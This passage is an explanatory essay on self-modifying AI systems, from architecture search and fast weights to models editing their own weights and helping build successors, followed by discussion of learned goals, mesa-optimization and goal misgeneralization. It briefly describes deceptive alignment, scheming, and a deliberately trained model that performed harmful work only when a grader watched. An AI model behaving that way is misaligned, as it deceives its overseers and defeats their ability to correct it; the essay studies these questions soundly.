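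In SPARK, by contrast, the model writes new operations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search*, divide the architecture's code into two regions, one for the operations and one for how the network uses them. Each edit may change only one region, and the system rejects any edit that changes something else. On 30 tasks where networks imitate classic algorithms, the resulting architectures averaged 83.91% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, compared with 75.98% for the reference architecture.

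A better test is whether the search can produce an operation that nobody had listed as an option:

| System | What the search produces | Does it write code? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | A list of layer settings | No, it selects |
| DARTS | Shares for operations that are already in the code | No, it selects |
| LM-Searcher | A string of digits | No, it selects |
| Uzun and colleagues' system | A full program with new layer widths | In form, but it selects numbers |
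| LLMasTool | A new arrangement of existing modules | Mostly selects |
| AgentNAS | New modules, then a combination of them | Writes first, then selects |
| SPARK | New code in one of two regions | Yes |
| AutoML-Zero | A learning program made of basic instructions | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, ASI-Arch, autoresearch | New versions of code that people supplied | Yes |

Programming and architecture search differ in degree, depending on how small the pieces are and how freely they combine. Programmers also choose from a menu, because every programming language has a limited set of instructions, and AutoML-Zero has a menu of 65 operations. But a few basic instructions can combine into an operation that the menu's designers never thought of, such as a new rule for updating weights. The menus of Zoph and Le and of DARTS contain finished layers, which a search can rearrange but not change internally.

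The systems that write code do part of a programmer's work, and their results are easier to read than weights. But a programmer usually knows why a line is there, while a search keeps it because the score went up. In AgentNAS's repeated runs on a language-identification task, the final search lowered the typical error on the data used for choosing architectures from 7.47% to 6.92%, but the typical error on the test data rose from 1.16% to 1.83%.

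## When does a trained system modify itself?

In ordinary training, separate code computes the changes to a network's weights. The gradient used to compute them depends on the current weights, but that does not make the network self-modifying, just as a program does not modify itself when a programmer edits it based on its current text.

A chatbot, by contrast, changes part of its own state with every word it writes, because each word joins the context and affects what comes next. This change is small. It disappears with the conversation and leaves every weight alone. People who say that an AI system "modifies itself" may mean this or something much larger, so it helps to ask which part changes and what computes the change:

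| What changes | What computes the change | Does it last? | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The model's weights, which determine its next words, along with users and tools that add text | Until the conversation ends, unless a program saves the text | All stored weights and the architecture |
| Fast weights | The network's own outputs, inserted into a fixed formula | Usually until the input ends | The slow weights and the formula |
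| Stored weights, by ordinary training | Training code, from the data, the loss and the current weights | Yes | The architecture and the training code |
| Stored weights, by training on data the model wrote | An optimizer, from the model's examples and settings | Yes, if someone keeps the new weights | The architecture, the optimizer and the test |
| Stored weights, by direct editing | Code that the model writes | Yes, if someone keeps the new weights | The architecture, the editing tools and the test |
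| Agent code (the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions) | The language model, working through the agent's current code | Yes | The model's weights, and usually the search procedure |
| Training code and architecture of a successor | People and existing models together | Yes, in the successor | The existing model |

### Weights that change with every input

Fast weights are weights that a network rewrites while it processes its input. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the usual design as two networks. Ordinary training sets the slow weights of the first network, which then stay fixed. The first network controls the fast weights of the second, which serve as short-term memory. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 1991.

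For each input, the slow network outputs a key k, a value v and a step size β between 0 and 1. The delta rule then changes the fast weights W so that the key returns something closer to the value:

W′ = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Suppose the fast weights are (2, 5) and the key is (0.8, 0.6), so the memory returns 4.6. If the new value is 5.6 and β is 0.5, the error is 1, and the rule adds 0.5 × 1 × (0.8, 0.6) to the weights. They become (2.4, 5.3), and the same key now returns 5.1, halfway to the new value. With β = 1, they would become (2.8, 5.6), the same edit that ROME's formula made in the earlier example when all kinds of keys were equally common.

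The delta rule is also a gradient step on half the squared error, with the key as the input and the value as the target. So the slow network supplies the training example and the step size, and a fixed formula computes the weight update. Linear attention uses a simpler formula that adds the new value without subtracting the old one. In the same example, its weights would become (6.48, 8.36) and the key would return 10.2, the sum of both values.

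Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models use a version of fast weights called Gated DeltaNet, in which old contents also fade, so these models rewrite some of their weights with every token they read. But calling this self-modification is partly a choice of words. Irie and Gershman describe the matrix of fast weights as the hidden state of a recurrent network, which people would normally call memory. The slow weights determine what to store and how strongly, and they never change while the model is in use.

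### A matrix that rewrites itself

Another network could rewrite the slow weights, but then its own weights would be fixed. However many levels someone adds, the top network's weights stay fixed. To avoid this, Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s a single network that could change all of its own weights. It had special outputs for selecting a weight by its number and changing it.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced these individual changes with the delta rule, which can change a whole matrix at once. In their version, a single matrix W does everything:

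1. From the input, W computes the layer's output, a key k, a query q and a step size β.
2. W then processes the key and the query, which gives Wk and Wq.
3. The delta rule changes W so that its response to the key moves towards Wq.

The delta rule also changes the parts of W that produce the keys, queries and step sizes, so each update can affect how W makes the next one. Gradient descent sets only W's initial values. The delta rule itself and the network's other layers stay fixed.

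Irie and colleagues tested the self-referential matrix on six video games at once, using levels that were not part of training. It scored 20.0, while the same network without self-modification scored 15.3. But an ordinary fast-weight network scored 18.6, and its score and the self-referential matrix's each varied by almost 2 points between tests. The self-referential matrix had a clearer advantage when a stream of images switched from handwritten characters to photographs. Its accuracy on the photographs was 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary fast weights. On simpler image tasks, the two did about equally well.

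Most of the benefit in the games therefore seems to come from having fast weights, and less from letting the matrix change how it updates itself. The researchers also found the updates hard to interpret. The step sizes stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could range from 0 to 1. Irie and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees such changes will preserve the network's training objective in the long run.

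### Training while the model is in use

Test-time training updates a model's weights by ordinary gradient descent while the model reads its input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to help language models process very long texts. A standard transformer looks back at every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. The paper's model looks back at only about the last 8,000 tokens and relies on its weights for information from earlier ones.

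After roughly every 1,000 tokens, the software measures how well the model predicted them and takes a gradient step, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 128 steps. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. The attention layers stay fixed because updating them made training unstable. Each block that changes also contains a second, fixed layer, which protects what the model had already learned.

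The starting weights matter a lot. In a small model with no attention, gradient steps from normally trained weights helped only slightly. Tandon and colleagues then added an outer loop, as in MAML, that chose starting weights for their performance after the updates. With these weights, the small model did almost as well as one with full attention. In models with 3 billion weights, the method kept up with full attention as texts grew longer and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

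Other researchers have since added test-time training to finished models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports gains of 5.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B on questions about long documents.

When the text comes from a user, this is ordinary training that continues during use. People wrote the update rule, and the user supplied the data. But Tandon and colleagues' model also takes a gradient step whenever it has written enough tokens of its own. Its output then becomes training data, so the model helps determine its own weights, though it has no control over the update rule.

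The difference from fast weights is also slight. In related methods, each layer learns to predict values from keys during use. Tandon and colleagues note that if the part that learns is a single matrix, the method is equivalent to DeltaNet, the ordinary fast-weight network that Irie and colleagues used for comparison.

### A model that writes its own training data

A language model can have more influence over its training if it writes the examples on purpose. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method developed at MIT. SEAL uses a process with two loops in which a model learns to write data that will be useful for fine-tuning it.

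In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of implications, such as restated facts and conclusions that follow from them. A standard optimizer then fine-tunes the model on this list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. In the outer loop, the training code compares several such lists and trains the model to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers.

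The main test used passages from Wikipedia and a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights:

| Training data for the update | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
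| The passage and the model's implications, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so how the model rewrote the information mattered. The outer loop improved this rewriting enough for a small model to match GPT-4.1, and to beat it with 200 passages. In another experiment, on visual puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights chose settings such as the step size and decided how to vary the examples. After training in the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. However, the experiment covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a good choice of settings could solve them.

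SEAL involves more self-modification than ordinary fine-tuning because the model's output largely determines what the optimizer learns from. But the optimizer still computes every weight change, and people supplied the questions used to judge which data was good. The model also doesn't have to teach itself. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the data for a student, and GPT-4.1's results with single passages suggest this would work well.

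The model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Testing a single list also took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required fine-tuning the model and running it again.

More generally, a model's conduct during training can influence its own updates whenever the training code learns from what the model does.

### A model that edits a copy of itself

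In November 2026, researchers also removed the optimizer. GPT-6 Astra had already repaired a much smaller model by editing that model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights the same kind of task on its own weights.

The model could read and change the weights in Python, but the system blocked gradients and optimizers. In each session it could use up to 20 rounds of forward passes to examine internal activity or compare the edited and unedited versions on practice problems. It received a description of its most common failure, running out of tokens before finishing an answer. In one session's starting report, 80.5% of its answers to maths problems hit the token limit, but 96% of those it finished were right.

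Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions in which the system checked the final edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model found no edit worth keeping in three sessions and withdrew its edit after the check in two more. It submitted the other three, which the researchers tested on 490 maths problems that no session had used:

| Version | Correct answers | Main change |
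|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2% | None |
| Session 1 | 57.8% | A large change to one setting in 7 layers |
| Session 2 | 61.3% | A change to one direction in the last layer |
| Session 8 | 63.8% | A small change to one setting in 48 layers |

The gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance, but the gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large for that. In the best edit, the model changed stored weights that control its fast weights. It added 0.5 to a number that controls how quickly memory fades in its Gated DeltaNet layers, which make up 48 of its 64 layers. According to the model's explanation, this made the memory fade faster, so long reasoning was less likely to get stuck.

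As with Astra's repair, the edit probably didn't teach the model new mathematics. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is enough to account for the 6.6-point gain. The result is still useful because the edited model keeps the improvement without extra instructions or computation.

The gains did not build on each other. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but every session began with the original weights, so each new edit replaced the last one. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, and three independent results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. To test whether self-editing compounds, researchers would have to let the edited model run the next session on itself, which Fan and colleagues suggest as future work.

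Even within a session, the model that did the editing kept its original weights. Its edits went into a copy, and its only information about their effects came from tests on that copy. This is safer than editing the running model, because a bad edit can't damage the editor's ability to undo it. Programmers take the same precaution when they test a new version of a program before installing it.

Smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, which reduced its score in its own tests to zero, and withdrew the edits only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their results fit this conclusion, but they cover only one family of models and one completed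 session for each smaller model on its own weights.

They also asked the largest model to repair a damaged copy of itself. Eight rows of one matrix had been overwritten with noise about 200 times as large as the normal variation in its weights, and the copy got every problem wrong. The model found the damaged matrix by looking for unusually large weights, then limited the size of the largest weights in that matrix and in 19 others. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

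A short script could also have found this fault, because one weight was 1,397 times the typical size in its matrix. When the researchers tried weaker noise, it hardly affected the model's accuracy. However, the repair also restored abilities the model hadn't tested. The model worked only on written maths problems, but the copy's average score on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%.

### Proving that a change will help

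Programs can rewrite themselves too, and theorists worked out an ideal version long before language models could write code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what people know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. The search looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would give higher expected utility than leaving everything as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof search.

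"Leaving everything as it is" includes continuing to search, so the proof must show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, given its axioms and its starting search method.

Such proofs are hard to find. If a program sorts the same list twice, one can prove that removing the second sort saves time and gives the same result. But nobody can prove that a language model will fix more bugs with a new search tool, because that depends on how the model responds to the tool. Gödel's theorems also imply that some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, so even a machine with unlimited time must ignore some good changes. And if the axioms describe the environment or people's wishes wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful.

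### Testing whether it helped

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights stayed fixed. Only the Python code changed:

1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one.
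2. It picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. The agent reads records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and makes it in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The changes were the kind a programmer might make. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing specific text, and they began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one.

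These improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%. Weight edits rarely transfer this well, but the agent's code passes ordinary text to and from the model, which other models can also process.

A test is weaker evidence than a proof, and the scores that guide a search tend to be too high. On Polyglot, another set of coding tasks, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both. Most of the improvement carried over to the full benchmark, and the rest was luck or a better fit to those 50 tasks.

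But testing lets the system explore changes that nobody could justify in advance. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would have needed a proof before accepting either change, whereas the archive kept both agents so that later changes could build on them. A version without the archive always continued from the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder.

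When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, instead of letting improved agents modify themselves, progress slowed much sooner. Of all the cases here, this is the best evidence that one improvement can help produce the next. This result depends on the agent's task being coding, because modifying the agent is itself a coding problem. An agent that got better at diagnosing diseases wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting its code.

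The system couldn't change the language model or the procedure that maintained the archive and chose which agents to modify. Zhang and colleagues leave changing either one for later work, including letting an agent rewrite the code that trains its model. They warn that if the tests don't measure safety, repeated changes could make the agents less safe while their scores rise. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. Because the changes were in ordinary code, people could read them and return to an earlier version.

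Other systems relax some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

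### Models that help build their successors

The largest version of this process takes place at AI companies, where models help to write the code that trains later models. AlphaEvolve had already shortened the training of Google's Gemini models, which it also used to write its edits. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave much broader figures on how the company uses its Claude models:

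| Result | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | The share of new lines in Anthropic's production code that Claude wrote, as of May 2026 | People still set goals and review the code |
| 8 times as much | Lines of code added per engineer per day in spring 2026, compared with 2024 | More lines don't mean equally more progress |
| 52 times as fast | How much Claude Mythos Preview sped up code that trains a small model | The result depends heavily on how slow the code was at first |
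| 97% | How much of a performance gap Claude agents closed in a safety experiment | People chose the problem and the scoring |
| 64% | How often a judge preferred Mythos Preview's next research step to a person's | The test used moments when the person had taken a detour |

The first two results are about the amount of code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the typical estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which the company thinks is also somewhat too high. The Decoder also concluded from the report that the real gain is unclear.

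The other results are closer to research. In the speed test, Claude had to make training code run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 had managed a threefold speedup in May 2025, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup on this test doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all had the same task.

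In the safety experiment, agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But their method didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as those the company sells.

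The 64% comes from 129 moments that Anthropic picked in which a researcher's next step turned out to be poor, and another Claude model judged the alternatives. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than people, but it does suggest progress, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 51% on the same 129 moments a few months earlier.

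### Is this recursive self-improvement?

Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and says "We are not there yet." According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the term still spread on social media after the company published its figures, which mostly concern its software engineers' productivity.

Claude helps to build better versions of Claude, but calling this recursive self-improvement is probably too loose a use of the term. Programmers have long used one version of a compiler to compile the next, and the new version may be faster as a result. Nobody calls that recursive self-improvement, because people decide what to change and write the changes. The comparison is becoming less apt because Claude now does much of the writing and some of the deciding, but people still choose most of the goals.

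The disagreement is mainly about how much the remaining human work matters. Anthropic discusses an objection to its own argument, that choosing the right problems is the most important part of research, so automating everything else won't lead to a system that can advance AI alone. The company replies that ideas on the scale of the transformer are rare, and that most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude is already good at this. It also argues that development can keep accelerating while people set the direction, because each person can oversee far more work than before.

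This is plausible, but the slower parts of a process limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, while people do the other 20% at the same speed. The total time falls to 0.08 + 0.2, or 28% of the original, so the work goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time, the work would go only five times as fast. Anthropic reports such a bottleneck in code review, where its staff now have trouble keeping up with the code Claude writes. Computing power could become another, since experiments take time to run whoever designs them.

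Comparing generations of models would give better evidence of recursion, because it would show whether each model speeds up the development of the next by more than the previous one did. Anthropic's figures show that newer models do better at particular research tasks, but they don't separate the models' contribution to overall progress from the effects of more computing power and staff.

Even full recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense wouldn't require any model to change itself. When Claude writes training code for a successor, a separate training run produces the successor's weights, and Claude's own weights stay the same.

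## Does a trained system have the goal it was trained on?

A classical chess program contains a scoring function that a programmer wrote. A simple one gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. To choose a move, the program looks ahead through possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best score:

```
def choose_move(board):
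    return search(board, score)      # looks ahead, using score()
```

If the programmer raises the knight's value to 10, the program will start giving up rooks to save knights in its next game. Anyone can find the program's goal by reading one function.

A trained policy, meaning a network that goes straight from a situation to an action, has no such function:

```
def choose_move(board):
    return policy(board, weights)
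```

People train a game-playing network with a score, called a loss or reward, but the score is in the training code, which doesn't run while the network plays. Changing the score during play wouldn't change the network's moves. The score's only lasting effect is on the weights, and many different weights could have earned the same score. So when people say that a trained system "wants" to maximise its reward, they are making a claim about what the weights do, and we can't tell whether it's true from the training code alone.

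### What reward does to a network

In the most common reinforcement learning methods, reward is a number that determines how strongly the training code reinforces the actions that came before. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people misunderstand reward when they talk as if the agent's aim were to collect it.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and a single weight θ sets the probability of going right:

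P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5. If the agent goes right and receives a reward R, the training code changes the weight to

θ′ = θ + ηR(1 − P)

where η is the step size and 1 − P is the slope of log P. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of going right rises to 0.62. With a reward of 0, the weight would have stayed at 0. The updated agent contains no record of the reward. It is just more likely to go right, and if someone moves the reward to the left without training the agent further, it will still mostly go right.

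In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. A press would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if the agent already had such a plan.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually select agents that seek reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

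This shows that a system need not seek reward, but it still could, because an agent that seeks reward would score well too. Some systems do maximise a reward directly. In a reply to *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, a later essay by Turner, a reader points out that tree search does this, and that systems like AlphaGo combine it with trained networks. Like the classical chess program, these systems are still running code that looks for high scores when they play.

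Language models also complicate Turner's argument. They learn about rewards, tests and graders from text before reinforcement learning starts, so it can strengthen plans to please a grader from the beginning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. The version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on bad tasks came fairly close, since it helped with a terrorist plot only when a visible grader would score it. Training can therefore produce grade-seeking, but this case is little evidence of how often it does.

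### When training produces an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a trained network that works more like the chess program. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it did.

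Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Training searches for weights that do well on a base objective, such as a reward.
2. Some weights may make the network carry out a search of its own. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective.
3. The training code scores the network's behaviour. It doesn't check the mesa-objective.
4. Several mesa-objectives can therefore do equally well in training and lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

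In symbols, if π is the network's behaviour and θ its weights, training looks for

θ\* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The mesa-objective appears only in the second expression, so it affects the training score only through the behaviour it produces. That expression assumes that the network finds the best behaviour for its objective, which a real network may not do.

Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a door. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things would score the same. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, the first would go to a door and the second to a chair.

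More data doesn't always help. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp and not the button. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same reward and training doesn't favour either.

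Hubinger and colleagues also think training may favour a substitute for the base objective that is easier to compute. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain.

### When would search be worth learning?

Simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing from searching. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when a network faces many different situations. They use a toy model in which training has a total of P units of optimisation to spend. Building a search that contributes x units in every situation costs f(x). Training divides the rest among N situations, each of which needs different behaviour, so the total for each situation is

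(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best x is then N/2, as long as training can afford it:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two situations, because training can tune the network for each one. With twenty, it's best to devote all of the training to search, which the network can use in every situation.

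Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They add that a preference for simple solutions should favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. Memory should also make search more likely, as should a larger network, because it can represent more algorithms. A penalty on computing time or hand-written search code around the network should make it less likely. Gradient descent also has to reach search through small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be useless, so being able to represent an algorithm again doesn't guarantee that the network can learn it.

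The most worrying case in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper is deceptive alignment. If a mesa-optimizer has an objective that extends beyond the current training step, and it predicts that training could change this objective but will eventually end, then behaving well until training ends serves that objective. They wrote that systems of the time didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they left open whether future ones would.

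### The coin at the end of the level

A system can competently pursue the wrong thing whether or not it contains a search. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

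The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization because the agents' abilities carried over to the new levels but their apparent goal didn't match the reward.

In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline that ignored the coin. Even that advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters, which gives an agent more chances to run into the coin by accident.

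When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### Wrong goal or habit?

An agent that goes to the end of a CoinRun level may have learned that as a goal, or it may have learned a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way. In CoinRun, the two mostly look the same.

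Langosco and colleagues partly tested this by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back.

The training method uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So "the agent's goal" could mean the coin that earned the reward, the wall that the critic had learned to value, or the actor's movement to the right.

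A maze experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of something like a goal. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the agent still navigated to that corner, even in mazes it hadn't seen. The route to the corner often leads away from it at first, so a habit of moving up and right wouldn't be enough. Still, none of these experiments tested for search inside the network, and Langosco and colleagues say that the experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

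### Are wrong goals more likely because there are more of them?

Many goals fit any set of training examples, and most of them aren't the intended one. Some people conclude from this that a powerful AI system will probably end up with a wrong goal. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

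Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI system hides its aims from people until it can act on them. One argument for expecting scheming is that a schemer can have almost any goal, while a system that doesn't scheme must have a benign one.

Belrose and Pope point out that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit any given training set, far more fail on new examples than succeed. Yet trained networks often do well on new data, even when they are large enough to memorise random labels, so training doesn't pick a function at random.

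This is a strong objection to counting goals as if they were all equally likely, but a weaker reason for optimism. The CoinRun agents didn't pick a goal at random either, yet they learned the wrong thing with every random seed, probably because "go right" is easier to learn than "get the coin". Moving 2% of the coins changed the agents' behaviour without changing the number of wrong goals. Which rules are easy to learn, and whether the training data separates them from the intended rule, seem to matter much more than how many rules there are.

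### Future moves inside a chess network

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out whether it contains anything like a search. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a trained network with hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search. On its own, the network chooses a move in one pass through its 15 layers.

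The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. The first move makes sense only because of the third. Leela has a separate list of internal numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could check whether the numbers for the rook's final square affected Leela's choice of first move.

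Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on the original puzzle and on a slightly altered board with a different best move, then copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run. If this changed the network's choice a lot, that square held information the network was using.

Patching the third move's square in layer 10 had an effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Patching the altered square or the first move's square also had large effects, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

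They also found an attention head that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower. The connection is one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. A probe can show only that the information is present, so the evidence that the network uses it comes from the patching results.

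Jenner and colleagues tested a single line of play in difficult puzzles, which is less than a full search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

### Plans that researchers can redirect

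There is even clearer evidence of planning in Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how the game works.

For each square, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probe had only 160 weights, so it could hardly compute a solution itself. On a map of the level, its predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow from both ends, change when the way is blocked, and improve if the agent has to wait before its first move.

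Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the agent and 200 for a box. To make the agent or box take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of movement to the start of the long route. In the network's last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% for the box's. Random vectors of similar size worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

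Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*) found that they could read plans without probes in a network of the same design. Each plan is stored in sets of internal numbers called channels. For example, the numbers in one channel are high where a box will move right, and those in another are high where it will move down. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

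They also identified the weights that build the plans. Some of these weights extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it from the obstacle and erase its last steps. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 helped it solve a 40 × 40 level.

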